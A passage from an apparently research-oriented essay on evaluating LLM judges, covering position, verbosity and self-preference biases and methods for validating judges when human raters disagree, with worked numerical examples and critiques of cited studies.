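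Suppose a judge has an 88% chance of picking A when A is first and a 40% chance when A is second. The log-odds are 1.99 and −0.41, and their average is 0.79, which corresponds to a 69% chance of picking A without the position bonus. The most likely verdict changes with the order, but the judge still leans towards A overall, and recording a tie would hide that. With only one order, we couldn't tell how much of the 88% came from the response and how much from its position. Most judges return a verdict without a probability, so in practice the method has to estimate the bonus from many swapped pairs.

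This method works well for removing position bias but not for representing disagreement among human raters. It assumes that people and judges share the same underlying preference on each pair, and that their choices differ only because of the raters' error patterns and the judge's position bonus. If a judge always picks the reply that helps with the video game, the method treats this as evidence that the reply is better, even if people are evenly divided. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect separately from the judges' alignment with human preferences, which should make this mistake easier to avoid.

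Human raters also need a tie option. *BayesJudge* proves that the number of raters who would have called a tie can't be determined from forced choices between A and B. If half of the raters pick each response, they might all think the two are equally good, or they might all have strong preferences. Under forced choice, the replies about Canberra and those about the video game could therefore get the same human votes, and only the judge's flips would differ.

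## Verbosity bias and self-preference where people differ in taste

A swap test can't detect a judge's preference for long answers or for answers it wrote itself, so researchers have to compare the judge's choices with some other standard of quality. On a contested item, the result depends on which standard they choose.

Of the two answers about gold and silver necklaces, one is 356 words long and the other is 53. If three out of five people prefer the long answer on pairs like this, a judge that always picks it matches every majority and shows no bias by that standard. Compared with the individual votes, though, the judge overstates how often people prefer long answers. It also picks the wrong answer on every such pair for a developer whose users want short ones.

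Verbosity plays a part in 38% to 44% of disagreements between raters. Zhang and colleagues note that raters as a group tend to favour long responses, but individuals often differ in how much detail they want.

Human ratings can also reflect a preference for length that the raters might not defend. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people usually preferred the higher-quality of two outputs. The researchers then regenerated the lower-quality outputs so that the length difference was reversed, and returning annotators judged 300 matched comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over chance in picking the higher-quality output was associated with length. A judge that ignored length might therefore agree with such raters less often.

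People and judges don't mean quite the same thing by "verbose". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' verbosity ratings correlated with a text's raw length at 0.87, compared with only 0.44 for human raters. People may be rating whether the words were needed, which depends on the reader.

### Repeated lists, filler and elaboration

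In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with padding that hardly anyone would want. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy before the original, so that each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases (21 of 23), and GPT-4 did so in 8.7% (2 of 23).

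A judge that fails this test is wrong by almost any standard, but passing it doesn't rule out a strong preference for length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that padding an answer with obvious filler made it less likely to be chosen. But GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with the same content, and it always chose an answer with markdown formatting over one without. They conclude that verbosity bias is a preference for apparent substance rather than raw length. On a contested pair, such a judge would side with the raters who like detail.

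The direction of the bias also varies between judges. A 2026 paper on reducing bias in LLM judges, also called *Judging the Judges* but not the one by Shi and colleagues, tested five judges on answers paired with expanded versions. Three judges favoured the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was cut off partway, every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore seem to reward length only when it adds something.

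*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but this result is hard to accept as it stands. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, so 21 values this small are closer to zero than one would expect even from unbiased judges. MT-Bench also includes some very weak models, and any judge that preferred the fuller answers from better models would show a positive correlation.

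### What length control removes

The usual remedy is to control for length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's, publishes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long. A variant called AdapAlpaca compares answers that are actually similar in length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains that the AdapAlpaca researchers divided the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects the amount of information. They argue that long answers win mainly because they contain more information.

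If so, length control removes a benefit along with the bias. A rater who preferred the 356-word answer about necklaces may have wanted the information in it. A length-controlled score doesn't reflect that preference, just as an uncontrolled score from a judge that favors long answers doesn't reflect the preferences of raters who wanted the 53-word answer.

Zarei and colleagues measured the effect of length control on summaries of the Guardian articles. In the models' first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. Once the researchers enforced their length limit, the longer summary won about 57%. Length clearly affected the verdicts, but without human ratings we can't tell how many of the extra words in the first drafts improved the summaries.

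### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from length

Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons would not help. They start from the additive model used for position bias and add a bonus for elaborate answers. In their model, the log-odds that a judge picks answer A over answer B are

(quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (*x* of A − *x* of B) + position bonus

where *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the judge's bonus for elaboration. Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lower *c* by the same amount. The two changes cancel in every comparison, so the judge's verdicts are exactly as likely as before.

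Three invented answers show how this works:

| Answer | Quality, if the judge's bonus is 1 | Quality, if the judge has no bonus | Quality plus bonus, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, elaborate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, terse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, elaborate | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge's verdicts depend only on the last column. A usually beats B, either because the judge is biased towards elaboration or because A is better. Against each other, B and C each win half the time, either because the bias makes up for C's lower quality or because B and C are equally good. We could not determine which explanation is right from any further comparison among these answers.

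Position bias doesn't have this problem, because researchers can show the same answer in both positions, whereas each answer has only one length. Xu and colleagues measured how much evidence the comparisons gave about *c* in 48 sets of real verdicts. They got exactly zero each time, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical corrections for length usually assume that quality and length are unrelated, so they treat any link between length and winning as bias. They help when the assumption is roughly true and do harm when long answers really are better. In one set of simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

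On SummEval, where longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. But SummEval's crowdworkers gave ratings almost unrelated to length, so whether a preference for longer summaries counts as a bias on this dataset may depend on which panel supplies the human scores.

They avoid the problem by writing each answer twice, once tersely and once elaborately, and assuming that both versions have the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the bonuses. Comparisons of eight answers written both ways gave some evidence about *c*, and comparisons of forty gave about sixteen times as much.

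Writing each answer with and without elaboration works well when the elaboration adds nothing, as in their experiment. On a contested item, raters disagree about whether the two versions are equally good, and someone who likes detail would prefer the elaborate one. The method can therefore measure how much a judge favors elaboration, but not how much it should.

### Fifteen judges, cheap and expensive

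Xu and colleagues used answers with known quality to compare 15 judges. Each set held 30 answers made up of true and false statements, and about half had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. Exactly five answers in each set were entirely correct. The researchers checked how many of those five each judge ranked in its top five, with and without a correction for elaboration. These are seven of the 15 judges:

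| Judge | Sets of answers | Elaboration bonus | Best answers found | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

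The paper concludes that the bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The results support the claim about cheap judges, although only Llama and one other judge had enough sets for a statistically significant improvement. The claim about frontier judges is based on one to three sets per judge.

A judge can also get a perfect score with a nonzero bonus for elaboration. The five best answers had no false statements and every other answer had at least one, so a judge that could spot errors would find the best five even with a moderate bonus. Taken at face value, Sonnet's bonus of 0.46 would make it pick the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 61% of the time. That bonus does no harm when the alternative contains an error, but it could decide many contested pairs in which both answers are correct.

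### From win rates to self-recognition

Self-preference raises the same difficulty, since a model may favour its own answers because they are better, because of their style, or because it recognises them as its own. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers said they could not determine whether the bias existed because the differences were small and the data limited.

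Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They used summaries of 2,000 news articles, written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 could tell which of two summaries was its own 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

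They also labelled the summaries with their sources and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their name on it, even when the label was false. This is good evidence that being told who wrote a text can affect a judge's verdict. But the effect wasn't clear on the other dataset or with Llama 2, and judges don't normally see such labels.

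### Familiar text and noisy votes

Another explanation is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured predictability with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. Most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and for most this was equally true whether or not they had written the answer. That suggests familiarity matters more than authorship. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference.

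Their figure for GPT-4 came from Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of GPT-4's self-preference.

Disagreement among people could produce a gap that large even if the judge were perfect. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, each user votes for the better answer 90% of the time, and the judge always picks the better answer. Of every 1,000 votes, 860 go to GPT-4's answer, and the judge agrees with 855 of them, or 99%. The other 140 votes go to the other model's answer. Only 45 of those are for the better answer, so the judge agrees with just 32%. The difference between the two rates, 0.67, is the judge's measured self-preference.

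These assumptions are plausible. In the actual data, users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, close to the 86% here. Two people who each picked the better answer 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases, about as often as the MT-Bench experts did. GPT-4 may still have favoured itself, but we can't tell by how much from the 0.52. Collecting several votes on each pair would help separate slips from cases where most people preferred the other answer.

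In the example Wataoka and colleagues give, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Both answers are good, as the researchers say, so their disagreement looks more like a difference in taste than an error.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

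Researchers can check which answer is right on maths questions, factual questions and code. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a maths problem and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time.

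But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer. Models did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

This could be self-preference, but a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which model did. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found that judges also tend to pick wrong answers from other, more capable models. When only the weaker of two models was correct, judges often identified the correct answer less than 20% of the time. Strong models may write more convincing wrong answers, including when they judge themselves.

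In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 30%. It had trouble judging the problems but showed no sign of favouring itself.

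Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The reduction was about 99% on the maths problems, 89% on code, 83% on translation, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions that test truthfulness. Seven of 11 judges still showed self-preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with definite answers, so it can also occur on objective questions.

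On open-ended tasks, the researchers used data and methods from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which a panel of other language models decides which answer is better. The apparent self-preference that remains is larger on these tasks, and differences in taste could also explain this. A judge that disagrees with the panel about style, and writes in the style it prefers, would appear to favour itself even if it ignored who wrote each answer.

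### Equal answers and model families

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference using answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when comparing two other models.

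Only eight of the 20 models clearly favoured themselves, with LongCat-Flash-Chat scoring highest at +0.31. Nine favoured other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at −0.23, and three were close to zero.

The subtraction doesn't seem to remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes the longest answers, will choose its own every time. When it compares two other models, each answer takes a turn as the one being counted, so the rate is 50%. Subtracting that from 100% gives the judge a self-preference score of +0.5 purely for liking length. The study also reports results by type of task, but two of its tables give conflicting figures, so the results can't show whether the bias is stronger on open-ended requests.

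*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favoured answers from related models, without having any model judge its own answers. For each of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), it compared the support that family's answers received from a judge in the same family with the support they received from the other three judges. The Gemma judge, for example, gave Gemma's answers 54.3% support, while the others gave them 45.9% on average. Across the four families, support from the same-family judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher, with an average difference of 6.7.

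Comparing different judges' support for the same answers helps separate self-preference from answer quality. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have shown an apparent bias of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best. The same method would have made the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers were the weakest. The corrected lift was 7.6 points for both judges.

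Familiarity seems to account for much of the judges' bias toward answers from their own model family. Those answers were about twice as predictable to the judges, per word, as answers from other families. Controlling for this in a statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the bias. By contrast, Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had written some of the Guardian summaries.

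### Whether the biases are stronger where people split

No study appears to have measured either bias separately on items where people agree and items where they don't. Some studies have split their results by whether there was a clearly better answer, and they show that both biases occur even when there was one. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, favoured its own wrong answers when judging solutions to maths problems. LLMBar is a test set that pairs good answers with worse but superficially attractive ones. On one adversarial part of it, people had marked the longer answer as better in only 13% of pairs. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of those pairs and agreed with the human verdicts in 58%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, it chose the longer answer about as often as people did and agreed with 94% of their verdicts.

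Awuni and colleagues come closest to splitting their results by human agreement. Two researchers in language processing labelled 400 of the study's pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and agreed on 266. On these consensus items, the judges still favoured answers from their own model family after allowing for which answer the people preferred. The estimated family effect was 0.37 on the consensus items that could be matched to the judges' verdicts and 0.27 on the full dataset, but Awuni and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers because the samples differ. Testing whether self-preference depends on human agreement would require the effect for the 134 pairs on which the two people disagreed, which the study doesn't report.

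Under the additive model, a length bonus changes a verdict only when the judge would otherwise score the two answers about equally. Verbosity bias should therefore decide more verdicts on close pairs, and on pairs where people disagree mainly about length, than on pairs where one answer contains an obvious error. It should also matter less when one answer refuses and the other complies, if the judge already scores compliance much higher.

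Self-preference could also be larger on such polarised pairs, because the same training shapes both how a model answers and how it judges. A model trained to be cautious will tend to write cautious answers and may also prefer them, so it would appear to favour itself on a pair that splits people over caution. Replacing its answer with an equally cautious one from another model would show whether authorship mattered.

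To test these predictions, researchers could measure both biases separately on consensus, close and polarised pairs.

### A hundred pairs, thirty of them contested

Even a bias that affected only contested items could change a ranking without much effect on agreement. Suppose two models, X and Y, answer 100 prompts, and five people compare each pair of answers. All five prefer X on 35 pairs and Y on another 35. They split three to two on the other 30, with the majority favouring each model 15 times. X's answer is longer in all 30 contested pairs.

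The judge matches people on 64 of the 70 agreed pairs, with three mistakes in favor of each model, so each model still wins 35 of them. Without length bias, it also matches the majority on 18 of the 30 contested pairs, again with mistakes evenly divided. The table shows the results if it instead always picks the longer or the shorter answer on those 30.

| Judge's choice on contested pairs | Contested majorities matched | Overall agreement | Wins for X | Wins for Y |
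|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 18 of 30 | 82% | 50 | 50 |
| Always the longer answer | 15 of 30 | 79% | 65 | 35 |
| Always the shorter answer | 15 of 30 | 79% | 35 | 65 |

The bias lowers agreement by three points and moves X's win rate by fifteen. The two biased judges agree with people equally often but rank the models in opposite orders. Agreement on the 70 consensus pairs doesn't change, so a developer who validated only on those pairs would find no difference between the three judges.

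A bias can raise a judge's agreement with human raters. If the majority preferred the longer answer on 20 of the contested pairs instead of 15, the judge that always picked the longer one would agree with the human majority on 84 of the 100 pairs. It would still give X 65 wins, while the human majorities would give X 55. Counting individual votes instead of majorities would lower X's share of the human wins to 51%, because the less popular answer in each contested pair would get two-fifths of a win.

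Self-preference has the same effect if X comes from the judge's own family. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points. If that lift came entirely from contested pairs, and these made up 30% of the data, it would amount to about 22 points on those pairs. The 6.7-point average is also larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval, where the typical gap was about one point.

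The shift in the example is so large because the same model wrote the longer answer in every contested pair. If X had written the longer answer in 15 of them and Y in the other 15, a judge that always chose the longer answer would give each model 50 wins. Disagreements about individual items can therefore cancel out. Jha took the MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two panels gave different verdicts on 9.2% of these items but ranked the models identically. Disagreements caused by a judge's preference for long answers or for its own answers are less likely to cancel out, because a model that writes long answers tends to do so on many prompts, and all its answers have the same author.

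## Checking a judge when no single label is right

Matching a pooled label is a poor test of a judge on a pair like the two replies about the video game, because the label misrepresents the raters. Researchers have instead tried letting raters give more than one answer, comparing all the ratings rather than their median, giving contested items less weight, and asking judges to predict how people will split.

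### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

Most rating tasks use forced choice, so a rater must give one answer even when two seem reasonable. Someone may think a comment is toxic if it was meant seriously and harmless if it was a joke, but still has to pick "toxic" or "not toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose collecting response sets instead, in which each rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

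Suppose 100 people rate each of two comments, and raters who accept both answers pick each one half the time when they have to choose.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | "Toxic" under forced choice | "Toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| Comment 2 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 55 |

The forced choices are identical, but a website that removes comments when at least 60% of people could reasonably call them toxic should remove only the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task has an option for every combination of answers. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

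Scoring a judge starts with the share of people whose response set includes each answer. For the first comment, the shares are 0.70 for "toxic" and 0.60 for "not toxic". The judge then answers several times in the same format. If it marks "toxic" in 90% of its runs and "not toxic" in 30%, its squared error on this comment is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The judge's score is its average error over all items, so lower is better.

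Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They asked each model for forced choices and response sets. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency of SummEval summaries, a judge that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

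When the researchers ranked eight judges on the toxicity task by agreement with people's forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small came seventh. When they instead compared decisions based on response sets, Mistral Small came first and Claude did 30% worse, which was among the largest changes. On the SNLI sentence pairs, both methods picked the same judge in one comparison.

The datasets in this experiment contained only forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets by assuming how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried a range of values taken from the models. The results show that forced choice could lead a developer to pick the wrong judge, but not how often it does. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small sample would help estimate how often this happens. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings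 were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete information.

Response sets take raters more effort, and the share marking each score can hide which scores a rater chose together. If half the raters mark 1 and 2 on a five-point scale and the other half mark 4 and 5, the raters form two opposed camps. If half instead mark 1 and 5 and the other half mark 2 and 4, every rater is unsure. In both cases, each of the four scores has a share of 50%.

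A "maybe" option also helps only if the judge uses it properly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that check claims against evidence, found that the judges often picked a side when the correct verdict was "conflicting". The study then had four judges list the evidence for and against each claim before deciding. This corrected 24 of 44 such mistakes for one judge, and 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 for the others. In one test, it removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts but added 11 unjustified "conflicting" ones, so that judge had mostly just become more likely to answer "conflicting".

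### Comparing the spread of ratings

Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that works with ordinary ratings. Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of people's. It needs several human ratings per item, but not enough to estimate a spread for each item separately, because it groups items into bins by their median human rating (or their most common label, for choices). Within each bin, it pools all the human ratings into one distribution, *P*, and all the judge's ratings into another, *Q*. If *M* is the average of the two, the divergence for that bin is

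JS = ½ × Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ × Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

where the sums run over the possible ratings. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The final score is the average over bins, weighted by the number of items in each.

Here is an invented example with four summaries, three raters and three runs of the judge:

| Summary | People | Judge | Bin (human median) |
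|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 5 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

In the first bin, people and the judge each gave one 1, four 3s and one 5, so the divergence is 0. In the second, people gave only 4s, but half of the judge's ratings were 3s, so the divergence is 0.31. Each bin holds half the summaries, so the overall score is 0.16.

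The perfect result for the first bin is misleading because some people liked A more than B, and the judge leaned the other way on both. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss mismatches on individual items, so they recommend reporting it with agreement for each level of human consensus.

Their MT-Bench results show that the two measures can rank judges differently. On 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 61% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 50%. But Sonnet had the lower divergence, 0.13 against 0.18, and its estimate of the winning model's win rate was closer to the human estimate. Sonnet would be the better choice for estimating overall preferences, and GPT-4 for judging individual answers, although 38 comparisons are too few to be sure of either.

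Divergence is also hard to compare between consensus and contested items. For the coherence of SummEval summaries, Mistral Large 2 had a divergence of 0.69 on unanimous items and 0.30 on the most contested ones, so it appears to match human raters much more closely where they disagree with each other. Some of this gap is expected, because when every rater in a bin gives a 5, any other rating from the judge counts as a mismatch, whereas a wide spread of human ratings is easier to overlap with.

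### Weighting items by human agreement

Human-Ceiling Agreement, the measure that He and colleagues used for their software engineering judges, also avoids pooled labels. It needs at least two separate ratings per item on a numerical scale. For each item, one calculates three average distances:

- *C*, between one person's rating and another's
- *D*, between the judge's rating and a person's
- *R*, between a random scorer's rating and a person's

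The random scorer ignores the item and gives each score as often as people give it across the whole benchmark. An item's weight is

*w* = *R* − *C*, or 0 if that is negative

and the overall score is

HCA = Σ *w* × (*R* − *D*) ÷ Σ *w* × (*R* − *C*)

A judge that does no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1.

He and colleagues illustrate this with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where people use all five scores equally often overall.

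| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight | Judge's rating | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not needed |

The judge's score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 2.67 ÷ 4.44 = 0.60. What the judge does on the third item does not affect the score.

If all five ratings are equally common, the earlier pair of replies about Canberra has a weight of 0.3 and the pair about the video game has a weight of 0. The judge's score therefore can't show whether the judge always favours compliance on contested prompts like the one about the video game.

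In the real data, between 4% and 34% of items had no weight, depending on the benchmark and criterion. Half of the commit messages rated on "Why" were contested, but these had only 17% of the weight. On "What", the unanimous messages were 8.5% of the total and had 46% of the weight. Human-Ceiling Agreement is a sensible way to rank judges by how well they do on reasonably clear items without choosing a cut-off, but it measures very little of how they do on contested ones.

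A judge can also raise this score by staying in the middle. If three people rate an item 3, 4 and 5, their ratings differ by 1.33 points on average, but a judge that answers 4 differs from theirs by 0.67 points on average. A judge can therefore score above 1 without being better than people. On code readability, the multi-agent judge CodeVisionary scored 1.13 and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.01, but He and colleagues warn that this benchmark barely separates good judges from random scoring.

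### Judges that give a distribution

A judge can also report probabilities instead of a single verdict. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) takes the model's next-word probabilities for the allowed ratings and rescales them to add up to 1. It can then compare them with the share of people who gave each rating.

These probabilities help even when a developer wants only one score. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 60% chance of a 4, but gives the first a 40% chance of a 5 and the second a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that having the judge reason step by step first tended to narrow the distribution.

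But when a judge gives a label 60%, that figure may reflect how sure the model is of its own answer rather than how many people would agree. Claude 3 Sonnet was almost as consistent across runs on MNLI items that split human raters as on items where the raters were unanimous. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses this by training a judge to match the distribution of human ratings. For sentence pairs, *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) found that a few human explanations of different labels improved a model's estimate of how people would split, and *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that model-written explanations worked about as well.

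All these methods need a good estimate of the human distribution to compare with. If 60% of people would choose a label, the share among five random raters will typically differ from 60% by about 22 percentage points, and the share among 100 raters by about 5. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports that in ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 new labels per item, the majority label differed from the original on 22% of items.

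### Predicting how people will split

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how annotators split without training on those splits. The tasks were detecting hate speech, identifying emotions, and choosing the more helpful chatbot answer in HelpSteer2. Models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, estimated the share *p* of people who would give the positive label. The prompts included the annotation guidelines and told the models to consider why people might disagree.

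The researchers scored the predictions by the average difference between the predicted and actual shares, and by the correlation between the predicted and actual variance. The variance for a share *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when people split evenly.

Each measure can miss errors. If the actual shares on two items are 40% and 50% and the model predicts 10% and 20%, the predicted and actual variances correlate perfectly, although the model greatly understates the disagreement. If the model predicts 80% when the actual share is 20%, it gets the variance exactly right but puts the majority on the wrong side.

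The next table shows how often the first method in each row predicted the shares more accurately than the second. The contested set contains only items on which the minority included at least two people and made up between a third and a half of the raters.

| Comparison | Random items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the share, against sampling ten answers | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning models, against ordinary chat models | 62% | 18% |
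| Chat models with step-by-step reasoning, against without | 72% | 70% |
| Five worked examples, against none | 41% | 37% |

A developer who wants to know how people would split should therefore ask the model to estimate the split directly, instead of running it repeatedly and counting its answers. But repeated runs were usually better for predicting the majority label.

Ni and colleagues suggest that training the reasoning models with rewards for answers a program can check makes them worse at tasks with several valid answers. That is plausible, but confident predictions score especially badly on the contested set because every item has a minority of at least a third. A model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 points there, even though it couldn't tell one item from another. The correlation between variances would detect such a model, but the researchers calculated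 it only on the random items, where the reasoning models' disadvantage was not statistically significant.

Training on human ratings should help, but the reason isn't always clear. A model trained on the full spread of ratings may have learned which items divide people, or only how confident to be in general. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tried to separate these effects on 9,553 comments, each rated by five people for the severity of cyberbullying. It compared a model trained on the spread of labels with models that weren't, after calibrating all of them in the same way with human labels. The model trained on the spread still predicted the distributions better on all three measures, so calibration didn't account for its whole advantage. The title nevertheless recommends calibration over retraining, and calibration needs human labels too. Even the better model's predictions would need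 checking, since the error rate was 1.9 times as high on comments where fewer than four of the five people agreed.

A handful of human ratings may not be enough to calibrate a judge. Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled the scores of two fine-tuned judges to match people's ratings. With fewer than about 40 human-rated items, they couldn't rule out zero correlation between the rescaled scores and people's ratings. For one judge, the rescaled scores did worse than the original ones no matter how many items they used.

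Strong disagreement seems to be the hardest to predict. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between the predicted and actual variance of ratings on three datasets. Its models often underestimated the disagreement on polarised items, where raters held opposing views. A developer would most want a warning about these items.

### Removing contested items

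The simplest way to handle a benchmark's contested items, once identified, is to remove them, as Zhang and colleagues recommended after the WildBench audit. They argued that no ranking on a divisive prompt can be fair to every policy a developer might reasonably choose.

Researchers already commonly remove contested items when they validate judges. To measure accuracy on MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues used only the 1,132 of 1,814 items on which people were unanimous. Every remaining item then has a clear answer, but the result doesn't measure accuracy on the other 38%. Removing items can also leave very little data, and He and colleagues found that keeping only high-agreement items made confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide.

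Some methods use disagreement between judges to decide what to remove, which requires no human ratings. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) does this with the criteria in a scoring rubric. Each criterion gets the score

(1 + cases on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + all cases)

so one on which the judges agree in 8 of 10 cases gets 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and would be dropped at a threshold of 0.8. On JudgmentBench, this filter raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743.

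Part of that increase may come from keeping easier criteria, and the filter can't remove errors that the judges share. After filtering, the judges still tended to be more lenient than people, marking a criterion as met in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people. Kohli found the same kind of problem on sentence pairs, where all nine judges sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

### Reporting contested items separately

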